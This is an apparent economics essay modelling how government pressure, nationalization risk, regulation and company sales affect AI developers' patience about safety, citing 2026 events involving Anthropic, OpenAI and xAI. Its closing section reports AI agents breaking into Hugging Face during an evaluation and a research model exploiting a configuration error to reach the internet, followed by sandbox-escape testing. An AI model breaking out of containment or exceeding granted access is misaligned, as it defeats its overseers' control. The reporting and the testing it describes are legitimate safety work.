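In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company would not agree to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, recounts that the Pentagon had also threatened to make Anthropic supply the military under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private production for national defense.

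The designation was much less damaging than the threats. Mowshowitz thought the first announcement was so broad that enforcing it would have destroyed the company, but the formal notice was narrow. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, followed a financial contract that tracks Anthropic's expected value at its listing. That value fell about 14 percent, from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. The contract tracks the whole business, so it is a poor measure of the value of Anthropic's safety record, but it suggests that an unprecedented government attack left most of the company's prospects intact.

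In August, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan quotes the company's warning that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, because customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

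In June, the government intervened a second time by restricting exports of Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the restriction. Around the same time, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on two models at the end of the month, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico.

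Frequent but survivable quarrels like these add at most a few percentage points to the effective discount rate, but they may do more damage by lowering the payoff from restraint. The Pentagon lowered it when it punished Anthropic for refusing to do something the company considered dangerous. With the payoffs used throughout, R = 10, T = 16 and P = 6, a developer that expected its caution to cost it 1 a year in lost government business would have an R of 9. The critical discount factor would rise from 0.6 to 0.7, and the highest discount rate at which restraint pays with a one-year lag would fall from 51 to 36 percent.

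Politicians of both parties have also proposed that the government own part of the industry. In June, Trump said the United States might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to give the government half of the AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public, but warned that nationalization would speed up the fusion of corporations and government (Fortune, 2026).

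TBPN Digest (2026) describes Anthropic's position as closer to Intel's than to that of a lab in a new Manhattan Project. In 2025, the government took about 10 percent of Intel, mainly in return for grants it had already awarded, and did not ask for a board seat. If a similar stake cost an AI developer's owners a tenth of their future profits, s would be about 0.9. Under the Sanders bill, it could be 0.5. A founder who expected to lose half of all later profits would still receive the full gain from cutting corners before then.

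By autumn, the administration had turned to voluntary arrangements. On September 29, it issued an executive order on "super intelligence" and announced an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. A few days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

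Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the accord. In December, they agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the same date. The accord does not transfer control to the government, and no law enforces it. It makes nationalization seem somewhat less likely in the near term, but the administration changed course three times in a year and could do so again.

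### How owners behave when they fear expropriation

Economists first studied this problem in mines and oil fields. Long (1975), in *Resource Extraction under the Uncertainty about Possible Nationalization*, shows that an owner who may lose a deposit extracts it faster, as if applying a higher discount rate, because whatever is still in the ground may soon belong to someone else.

But extraction often requires investment, which the same fear discourages. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 2000) compared countries using an index of ownership insecurity. Where ownership was less secure, people cut down forests faster, as Long's argument predicts, but companies explored less for oil and produced less of it. Oil companies must spend heavily on wells years before they pay off, while logging requires little upfront investment.

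An AI developer can release a finished model within weeks and earn money before anyone takes it away, much as a landowner can quickly cut and sell a forest. A data center or a five-year alignment research program is more like an oil well, which needs heavy investment long before it pays off. Fear of nationalization should therefore lead developers to release models sooner and cut projects that pay off late, including the safety research most relevant to hidden faults.

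Anthropic's long computing contracts suggest that it is not very worried about nationalization, since a developer that expected a seizure would probably insist on shorter ones. But the contracts are weaker evidence if its suppliers would bear much of the loss, as they might in a bankruptcy.

American law would normally entitle owners to compensation, but compensation does not necessarily reward good conduct. When the federal government took over the railroads at the end of 1917, it paid the owners a yearly rent equal to each railroad's average earnings over three earlier years. A railroad that had raised its earnings by neglecting its tracks could therefore receive a higher rent than a careful one. Courts can also reverse a seizure. In 1952, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

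A government may choose not to seize a company, even if no court would stop it, when it gains more from the company's continued investment. Thomas and Worrall (1994), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, study a company and a host government that cannot make binding contracts with each other. If the government seizes the investment, the company never invests there again. An agreement can last as long as each side gains more from continuing it than from breaking it. In the best such agreements, investment starts small and grows, and the government receives most of its share late, so it always has future gains to lose by seizing the investment.

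Suppose that seizing a developer is worth 30 to the government once, while leaving it in private hands brings 5 a year in taxes and useful models. The government leaves the developer alone if 5/ρ is at least 30, where ρ is now the government's own effective discount rate, so ρ must be below 17 percent. An administration that counted only its two remaining years in office would gain at most 10 by waiting and would prefer to seize the developer.

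A government may gain little from seizing an AI developer. Schneier notes that frontier models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear, so a government that drove away the researchers would soon own an outdated lab. But the nationalization hazard is likely to rise with AI capabilities, because a government that believed the next model would be decisive would not be deterred by the prospect of losing later ones.

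### Expected rules can speed up development

Regulation usually leaves a developer's managers in place, but expecting future rules can change what they do now. In *Public Policies against Global Warming* (2008), the economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a "green paradox" in which owners of fossil fuels who expect stricter climate policy may sell their fuel sooner, raising emissions before the policy begins.

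An owner who can earn $50 from a barrel of oil now or $100 in ten years, and who discounts by 7 percent a year, will leave the oil in the ground because the later sale is worth $50.80 today. If the owner expects a $30 tax in ten years, the later sale is worth only $35.60, and the owner extracts the oil now. This result depends on the tax taking a larger share of earnings over time. If the tax starts immediately at $15 and reaches $30 in ten years, it takes 30 percent of either sale. Selling now then brings in $35, and the owner still prefers to wait.

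The evidence is mixed. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine, 2017) studies the collapse of climate legislation in the US Senate in April 2010. Coal futures prices rose afterward, apparently because people now had a reason to store more coal. The paper estimates that anticipation of the law may have increased carbon dioxide emissions by over 12 million tons while the Senate was working on it. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) found a similar response among forest owners in North Carolina. Owners near colonies of a protected woodpecker cut their trees earlier, before the birds could move in and trigger logging restrictions.

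Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014), in *Should We Be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, examined American coal use between the announcement of the Acid Rain Program, which limited sulfur pollution, and its start several years later. Coal became cheaper, as the green paradox predicts, but they found no evidence that power plants burned more of the high-sulfur coal the program would restrict. They attribute this to market conditions and to other regulations already in force. Firms that expect new rules thus have a motive to act before the rules take effect, but they also need the means to do so.

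Releasing an AI model does not use up a limited stock, as extracting oil does. The paradox is most likely to appear when a rule has a starting date and exempts whatever already exists.

In a hypothetical case, a developer finishes a model in October and is considering three extra months of testing, which would cost $100 million a month in delayed sales. From January, a new law will require a six-month government review of every new model but exempt those already on sale. If the developer does the extra testing, it misses the exemption and has to wait nine months before selling the model. The law therefore raises the cost of the extra testing from $300 million to $900 million. If voluntary tests counted towards the review, or if existing models also had to pass it, much of the incentive to rush would disappear.

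Developers can hurry a release more easily than a training run. If they already use all the chips they can get, they cannot train much faster, even if they fear a future limit on training. They can try to build more capacity before a limit arrives. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* reports that newly elected Democrats have promised to crack down on data center construction. That gives companies a reason to start building before any restrictions pass, although they would still depend on suppliers of chips and electricity.

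### Rules that weaken or reward a good record

An expected regulation can shorten a developer's planning horizon even if nobody rushes to act before it takes effect. Once a law requires every developer to run the same tests, a company that used to win customers by testing voluntarily loses that advantage. If developers expect this, a good testing record becomes less valuable to them even before the law takes effect. The law may well be worth having anyway, since it makes every developer test.

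Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses" on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic could therefore face new regulation even if it had no safety incidents of its own.

This creates a shared hazard much like the one in the race models. Suppose there are five developers, and each careless one adds 4 percentage points to the yearly hazard of a rule that wipes out the value of everyone's record, while each careful one adds 1 point. At a discount rate of 12 percent, the effective rate is 32 percent if all are careless and 17 percent if all are careful. Restraint over a fault that surfaces after two and a half years is worthwhile at effective rates up to 20 percent. If the others are careless, a developer that becomes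 careful alone lowers its effective rate only to 29 percent, which is still too high for restraint to be worthwhile.

Anthropic also says its caution could provoke some regulators. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes a warning about "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to the company's views. Newsbeast lists possible forms, such as investigations, selective enforcement, unfavorable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect employees. A prospectus lists dangers partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so their presence does not show that Anthropic considers them likely, but after the events of 2026 this warning is more than boilerplate.

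Strict rules could also send customers elsewhere. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the filing warns that tighter Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated places develop and grow faster, and that future American rules could limit where Anthropic may offer its models. If those competitors took much of the market, even a developer that customers trusted would have less business to protect.

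Rules that distinguish between developers can have the opposite effect. A government could give licences for the most capable models only to companies with good records, or shorten the review of new models for companies that pass several audits. Winston Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, models a regulator that inspects past offenders more often and punishes them more severely. Even when maximum fines are low, many companies comply because they want to stay in, or return to, the group that the regulator mostly leaves alone.

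| Rule expected with a 20% yearly hazard | s | ρ at a 12% discount rate | Longest detection lag at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tests for everyone, which halve the value of a record | 0.5 | 22% a year | 2.3 years |
| Tests for everyone, but customers still distinguish between developers | 0.9 | 14% a year | 3.6 years |
| A licence that favors good records | 1.2 | 8% a year | 6.4 years |

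The middle row is a cautious guess for the United States, where the government currently prefers voluntary measures and nobody knows what a later law would reward. A license would lengthen developers' planning horizons only if they believed the licensing authority would judge them on safety. If they expected it to favor political allies, as Anthropic has reason to fear, lobbying would seem a better investment than testing.

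The White House accord could come to reward companies that do well, because external auditors produce evidence about each one. So far, its requirements are much the same for every signatory, and the announced milestones include no benefit for those that do well. An audit also does little for a developer's reputation if customers never see the result.

### Selling a good name

The price an owner gets for a whole company, like the price a venture fund gets for its shares, depends on the company's reputation. In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), David Kreps used this to explain how a company can keep a good reputation for much longer than any of its owners work there. Each owner protects the reputation because they can sell it to the next one.

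Suppose an owner plans to sell a company in a year. The company's reputation earns an extra $1 billion annually, for which a buyer who discounts at 10 percent would pay $10 billion. Skipping safety tests would save $3 billion now, but if the resulting fault came to light before the sale, the owner would lose the $10 billion. In that case the owner does better to run the tests, because the sale price reflects future earnings at the buyer's discount rate.

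If a fault surfaces after the sale, the seller keeps the full price and the savings from skipping the tests. Buyers can protect themselves by paying part of the price later. If the buyer withheld $5 billion for three years and paid it only if no such fault had appeared, the payment would be worth about $3.6 billion to a seller who discounts at 12 percent. This is more than the seller would save by skipping the tests, so the seller would do them. For faults that take ten years to surface, the buyer would have to withhold more than $9 billion.

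A company's name is worth buying only if it still influences customers after the sale. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) shows how this can happen when customers cannot see that a company has been sold. They judge the name by its past results and continue to trust it, so a newcomer will pay for it. If they could see the sale, they would know that those results are not evidence of the new owner's ability, and the name would be worthless.

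Tadelis also shows that good companies cannot be the only buyers of good names, because a capable newcomer can earn a reputation through its own work and has less need to buy one than an incapable newcomer does. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) presents a model in which competent buyers are most likely to choose an average name and improve it. Incompetent buyers profit more from buying an excellent name and letting it decline, or from buying a bad one cheaply. If this applied to AI, a developer famous for its caution would be especially attractive to a buyer who did not intend to be cautious.

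Customers would almost certainly notice if OpenAI or Anthropic were sold, so the hidden trade described in these models cannot happen in its pure form. But much of what makes a developer careful can change without a public sale. Its safety researchers could leave, or a new majority owner could quietly shorten the tests, while the product kept its name and appearance.

Customers can react quickly when they notice a change of ownership. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepared training data for several leading developers, and hired its chief executive. Google and OpenAI soon moved to end their work with the company. They had reason to fear that Meta, a competitor, would learn their plans, so even a good record with them lost much of its value.

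### Deals that buy the staff

Since 2024, large technology companies have often hired an AI company's leaders and paid to license its technology instead of buying the company. The amounts below come from press reports.

| Company and date | Who left | Reported payment | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, March 2024 | Two of its three founders and most of the staff, to Microsoft | About $650 million | It turned from its consumer chatbot to business customers |
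| Character.AI, August 2024 | Both founders and some researchers, to Google | About $2.7 billion | It continued to run its chatbots under new management |
| Windsurf, July 2025 | The chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers, to Google | About $2.4 billion | Cognition, a maker of AI coding tools, bought the remaining business days later |

These deals separate the people who made past safety decisions from the company name associated with those decisions. The buyers paid mainly for skills and technology. If Microsoft would have paid the same whether or not Inflection's chatbot had a good record with its users, then s was close to zero in the founders' relationship with those users. The founders' reputation as researchers and managers survived because it was part of what Microsoft wanted. Founders who expect such a deal therefore have more reason to impress other AI companies than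 to protect their customers.

Character.AI's founders still faced legal claims after they moved to Google. In October 2024, two months after the deal, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued the company, its founders and Google, claiming that Character.AI's chatbot had contributed to his death. The defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several similar ones. People can remain legally liable after they change employers, and the company that hired them can be liable too, so liability can deter some faults that reputation cannot. Google had already paid for the licence and the staff when the lawsuit was filed, and a deferred payment would address this timing problem.

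The Windsurf deal shows that employees cannot count on a reward either. Most stayed when the company's leaders went to Google, and for a few days it was unclear what they would receive. Cognition then bought the company and promised all of them a financial share in the purchase. Cognition also had a reason to protect the product and brand it had acquired, but Windsurf's best-known people had just left.

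Smaller developers face a considerable risk of such a deal. With a hazard of 15 percent a year and s = 0.2, this risk would add 12 percentage points to the effective discount rate, as much as the whole discount rate assumed here. The largest developers face a much lower risk. The Korea Times reports that investors valued Anthropic at $2.01 trillion when trading began, more than almost any buyer could pay, and that the founders could decide with their votes whether to sell. For a company of this size, a hazard of 1 percent a year and s = 0.5 would add only half a point. A competitor could still hire away an important team, but the remaining managers would keep the company and most of its reputation.

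xAI changed owners without changing hands in the usual sense. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026 in exchange for shares that valued it at about $250 billion, and Elon Musk controlled both companies. Since he was still in charge afterwards, nearly all the reward for a good record, or the penalty for a bad one, stayed with him. For the person who matters most at xAI, s was close to 1, and the merger did little to make him less patient.

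Because Musk was on both sides of the merger, its price is poor evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid, and so of whether buyers ignore safety. The merger valued xAI higher than the roughly $230 billion at which investors had bought its shares in January, even though regulators in several countries had begun that month to investigate its chatbot Grok for producing sexualized images of real people without their consent.

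The merger also changed xAI's incentives for restraint. SpaceX earns money from rockets and satellite internet, so xAI is less likely to run out of cash than it was on its own. xAI also has more to lose, because a serious failure could now damage SpaceX's business with governments and other customers. But AI is now only one part of a larger company, so Musk could absorb the loss of xAI's reputation more easily than the founders of a company that sells only AI.

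## Combining the estimates into one rate

The formula ρ = r − γ + Σ h(1 − s) combines the separate estimates into one yearly rate. In an invented example, a developer's discount rate is 12 percent. Its leaders put the median date for transformative AI three years away and think nobody will care about today's safety record after that. They also see some risk that the company will run out of cash, be taken over by the state or be sold.

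| Input | Hazard rate h | Surviving share s | Points added to ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate r | | | 12.0 |
| Arrival of transformative AI | 23.1% (ln 2 / 3) | 0 | 23.1 |
| Running out of cash | 3% | 0 | 3.0 |
| State takeover | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Sale | 5% | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Effective discount rate ρ | | | 42.1 |

The stakes do not grow in this case, so γ is zero. At a rate of 42.1 percent, a dollar due in a year is worth 66 cents today, and the planning horizon is about 2.4 years. With the critical discount factor δ* at 0.6, restraint is worthwhile if punishment follows within 0.511/0.421 years, or about 1.2 years. The developer would therefore guard against a security weakness that attackers find within a year but neglect a fault that surfaces after three years.

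Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If a fault took fourteen months to surface, most customers would already be using a newer model. The developer would lose business only if customers held the old model's fault against the company.

### Changing one input at a time

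Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | ρ | Longest detection lag at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 1.2 years |
| Median for transformative AI of 1 year | 88% | 7 months |
| Median for transformative AI of 24 years | 22% | 2.3 years |
| Half the value of a good record survives the arrival | 31% | 1.7 years |
| Payoffs grow by 30% a year | 12% | 4.2 years |
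| Discount rate of 10% | 40% | 1.3 years |
| Discount rate of 15% | 45% | 1.1 years |
| No risk of running out of cash | 39% | 1.3 years |
| Cash hazard of 20% | 59% | 0.9 years |
| State takeover of 14% with s = 0 | 54% | 1.0 year |
| Sale of 15% with s = 0.2 | 53% | 1.0 year |

Near the starting values, each percentage point added to ρ shortens the longest lag by about ten days, whichever input it comes from, so an input matters in proportion to its uncertainty. Plausible discount rates for the funders of AI developers run from about 10 to 15 percent, a spread of 5 points. The arrival hazard runs from 3 percent at the longest median in the table to 69 percent at the shortest, a spread of 66 points. Even a modest doubt about whether a good record survives the arrival therefore matters more than the full range of plausible discount rates.

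Payoff growth appears to have the largest effect, but the table's figure of 4.2 years holds only if growth never stops. When rates change over time, the condition e^(−ρL) ≥ δ* has to be replaced with a more general one. Restraint is then worthwhile if at least a fraction δ* of the present value of all future payoffs lies beyond the detection lag. With δ* at 0.6, punishment has to begin before 40 percent of that value has passed. If payoffs grow by 30 percent a year for five years and then stop growing, the longest lag that still supports restraint is 2.3 years. If growth stops after two years, the limit is 1.6 years.

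The payoffs from cutting corners matter about as much as beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive. If punishment left the developer with nothing, δ* would be 0.375 and the longest lag would be 2.3 years, the same lag as when the median forecast for transformative AI moves from 3 to 24 years. If the developer expected to get away with half its violations, δ* would be 0.75 and the longest lag would be about eight months. Regulators and customers can make detection more likely and punishment harsher, but they have little influence over a chief executive's forecasts.

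The inputs tend to move together. Suppose AI progress disappoints and the median for transformative AI moves to 24 years. That alone would make the developer more patient, but disappointed investors might also refuse to fund the developer. If the cash hazard rose to 20 percent, ρ would be 39 percent and the longest lag would be 1.3 years, barely longer than at the start. A developer that depends on investors' enthusiasm could therefore be impatient whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

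### Five kinds of developer

The ranges below are judgments that apply the same method to real companies. They leave out payoff growth because nobody has measured how fast the value of a good safety record is rising. The columns between the developer's name and ρ show percentage points added to the rate.

| Developer | r | Arrival | Cash or loss of the parent's support | State | Sale or change of leaders | ρ | Longest lag |
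|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10–12 | 9–35 | 2–4 | 3–7 | 1–3 | 25–61% | 0.8–2.0 years |
| OpenAI | 12–15 | 10–46 | 5–19 | 2–5 | 1–3 | 30–88% | 0.6–1.7 years |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | 10–12 | 6–23 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 0–2 | 18–44% | 1.2–2.8 years |
| xAI | 10–15 | 6–35 | 1–5 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 19–64% | 0.8–2.7 years |
| Chinese developers | 10–20 | 3–23 | 0–20 | 1–10 | 0–5 | 14–78% | 0.7–3.6 years |

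The top of each range assumes that every input is at its worst at the same time, which is unlikely. Most of each range's width comes from the arrival column, which also has the weakest evidence. If every company's leaders expected transformative AI in three years and no record to survive it, ρ would be 43 to 65 percent at OpenAI and 35 to 44 percent at Google DeepMind and Meta. The longest lag would be about 9 to 14 months at OpenAI and 14 to 17 months at the other two. The difference in their finances therefore changes the longest lag by only a few months.

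Anthropic's finances and control are the best documented, because its prospectus sets out who votes, how much cash it has and how much it owes. Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter operating cash flow at about $2.6 billion, which supports a low cash hazard. The arrival term is a guess based on the forecast of one founder, Jack Clark. The upper figure applies if the game ends when an AI system builds its own successor and no record survives. The lower one applies if the race takes two more years to settle and half the value of a record survives. The state column combines the risk of a takeover with the cost of further disputes like the one with the Pentagon.

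Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks. The company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. The 2026 figure is about 80 percent above the company's earlier forecast, but the two-year total has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion.

The runway has therefore changed little. Tom's Hardware France reports that OpenAI had more than $100 billion at the end of September and had since raised about $15 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking. If it burns another $15 billion by the end of the year, which is a guess, it will have about $100 billion at the start of 2027 and $60 billion at the start of 2028. An older forecast in The Paypers (2026) put the 2028 burn at $85 billion, which would exhaust the money around September of that year.

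The chance that a later funding round fails is still a guess. OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. A successful listing could bring its cash hazard close to Anthropic's. The arrival term is also uncertain, because it treats a company's target for an automated researcher as if it were a forecast at even odds. The lower figure again adds two years and leaves a record with half its value.

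For Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, the known inputs are the parents' profits and the founders' voting control. Yeni Şafak reports that both parents are seeking new money for data centers, so they cannot pay for everything out of profits. Nearly everything else in their row is a guess. The arrival range, which is not based on any forecast by their leaders, runs from the Metaculus date, with half the value of a record surviving, to a three-year median with none surviving. Outsiders also cannot tell how long either parent would support a lab that was losing.

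xAI's row depends on SpaceX's accounts and Elon Musk's preferences, and only the accounts are public. SpaceX earned $4.4 billion in the third quarter, as Sriram (2026), in *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, reports. But it made $19.6 billion of capital investments, more than its whole revenue of $14.6 billion, and $16.4 billion of that went to AI. The $86 billion it raised by listing in June would cover little more than a year of such investments, so the cash hazard is not zero.

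Most of SpaceX's AI revenue comes from renting computing capacity to other developers, including Anthropic and Google. Income that does not depend on how Grok behaves raises R, T and P equally, so it cancels out of δ* and gives Musk no extra reason to be careful. But Anthropic is a rival as well as a tenant, and either side can cancel its contract with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore punish a reckless release by moving to another provider, if it could find the capacity.

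Ownership may change again. Committees at SpaceX and Tesla are studying a merger, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026), and Musk called it a good idea. If he led the combined company, s would be close to 1 and the merger would add little to ρ. The estimates of Musk's discount rate and succession plans are guesses, and the high figure in the last column before ρ allows for his sudden departure.

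The range for Chinese developers is too wide to support any conclusion about their patience. They include large profitable companies, such as Alibaba, and startups, such as Moonshot, so no single cash hazard fits them all. Their funders' required returns, their leaders' timelines and the terms on which the state might intervene are all guesses here. Prices are easier to observe, and Yeni Şafak reports that Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller protects its reputation only if each sale earns enough above cost. Moonshot's low price could therefore mean that it has less reason to protect its reputation, but it could equally mean that its costs are lower.

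### Errors that spoil an estimate

Counting the same risk twice makes a developer look too impatient. Dina reports that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Its borrowing cost, like a venture fund's target return, already includes compensation for the risk of failure. Share prices can also reflect such risks. In a scorecard published before Anthropic's filing, the investment data firm PitchBook (2026) expected investors to keep demanding a risk premium unless Anthropic showed a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. A discount rate that includes this premium already accounts for part of the risk that a supplier fails.

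One sign of double counting is that the separate hazards add up to more than the forecaster's overall estimate. In the invented example, the four hazards total 36.1 percent a year before allowing for surviving shares, which implies a 66 percent chance of at least one event within three years. Suppose the developer's leaders, when asked directly, put that chance at 50 percent. The total hazard would then be 23.1 percent a year, so either 13 percentage points are duplicates or some of the separate estimates are too high. A likely duplicate is a state takeover caused by the arrival of transformative AI.

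Distinct hazards can also depend on each other. This matters particularly for restraint between rivals, which ends if either of them disappears. If two developers each face a 10 percent yearly hazard from unrelated causes, the hazard to their relationship is 20 percent. If the only danger is a crash that would destroy both, it is 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh treat disaster as a shared event of this kind.

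The links between AI companies make such shared shocks plausible. Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic, supply it and resell its products. According to Yeni Şafak, the International Monetary Fund fears that if AI earns less than expected, share prices could fall, debts could become harder to repay and promised revenue could fail to appear, all at the same time. If a single shock, such as a halving of AI share prices, would change several of the hazards, it is safer to estimate the chance of the shock first and then its effects.

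A constant rate is misleading when the hazard is rising. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh allow the hazard of disaster to stay level or rise as technology advances. A level hazard fits the special case in which progress so far gives no information about how close the dangerous threshold is. Forecasts of transformative AI often imply a rising hazard. One sign of this is that a constant hazard with a three-year median gives a 21 percent chance of arrival in the first year, which many people who accept the median would find too high.

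If the arrival hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, with the median still three years away, the chance of arrival in the first year is only 7 percent. Yet the longest lag at which restraint is worthwhile falls from 1.2 years to about one year, because more of the arrival risk comes in the period when punishment would hurt. If transformative AI has not arrived two years from now, the longest lag will be about eight months. Rivals who foresee this have less future cooperation to protect, so the one-year figure may be too high.

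Uncertainty about the hazard has the opposite effect. If a leader thinks medians of one year and 24 years are equally likely, averaging the two hazards gives a ρ of 55 percent and a longest lag of 11 months. Averaging the payoffs instead gives a longest lag of 1.7 years, because most of the value of a good record lies in the case where AI comes late.

A company and its leaders can have very different planning horizons. If too few of Anthropic's founders remained to control their special share, the share would lapse only after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would then elect most of the board as before, and Anthropic could continue for decades. A founder deciding today might care about all of that time or only about the years they expect to be in charge.

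In the invented example, suppose the chief executive has a 15 percent yearly chance of leaving and would keep 40 percent of the reward for a good record after leaving. This adds 9 points to ρ and shortens the longest lag to one year. An estimate that would stay the same if the chief executive resigned tomorrow probably describes the company, not the person. The same distinction applies to promises. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This is evidence about his own horizon, which a successor might not share.

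Payoff growth can make a result absurd. In the example, growth of 40 percent a year reduces ρ to 2 percent and extends the longest lag to 24 years. At 43 percent, ρ is negative and the formula sets no limit on the lag.

Recent revenue growth is far too high to use as γ. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). That is a continuous rate of about 248 percent a year, many times any plausible discount rate. International Business Times reports that the company does not expect growth to continue at comparable rates. Revenue may also grow much faster than the value of a good safety record, for example if customers choose models mainly on price.

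The remedy is to assume that the growth ends at some date. If the payoffs in the example grew at 248 percent for one more year and then stopped growing, the longest lag would be 1.8 years. No growth rate could raise it above 2.2 years, because once growth stopped the developer would again look only 1.2 years ahead.

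## What developers' conduct reveals about their patience

Much of the uncertainty in those estimates comes from guesses about what the leaders of AI companies believe, and their conduct offers a check. A developer that gives up a known gain today for an uncertain later benefit cannot be discounting that benefit very heavily, or the exchange would not be worth making. Suppose a delay costs C now, and the developer expects it to avoid an average loss of B that would otherwise come L years later. It accepts the delay for this reason only if Be^(−ρL) ≥ C, so its effective discount rate is at most

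ρ = ln(B/C)/L.

If it refuses the same delay, its rate must be at least this high.

In its latest delay, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The cost isn't public, so the estimate here is illustrative. Suppose the new model would earn $20 billion a year more in profit than the older models. A six-week delay would then forgo $2.3 billion. Some computing capacity may also stand idle. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). If a sixth of that capacity goes unused for six weeks, Anthropic would waste another $0.7 billion, bringing the total cost of the delay to $3 billion.

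Suppose also that the delay reduces the chance of a disaster in two years' time that would cost the company $200 billion, about a tenth of its market value at the end of November.

| Fall in the chance of disaster | Expected benefit in two years | Highest discount rate at which the delay is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $2 billion | None |
| 2 points | $4 billion | 14% a year |
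| 3 points | $6 billion | 35% a year |
| 5 points | $10 billion | 60% a year |
| 10 points | $20 billion | 95% a year |

A developer needs less patience to accept a delay if it expects the delay to do more good. In the first row, even a perfectly patient company would lose money by delaying, so it would need some other reason to do so. Refusing a further delay can narrow the range of possible discount rates. If Anthropic thought the first six weeks would lower the risk by 3 points and another six weeks would lower it by 2, and it accepted only the first six, its discount rate would be between 14 and 35 percent.

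The timing of the cost also matters, because postponing pretraining loses no sales until the date the model would have gone on sale. If that date is six months away, the limit in the 3-point row rises from 35 to 43 percent. An impatient developer will therefore find it easier to postpone pretraining than to hold back a finished model.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI's own account, reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it also moved resources to safety.

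A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

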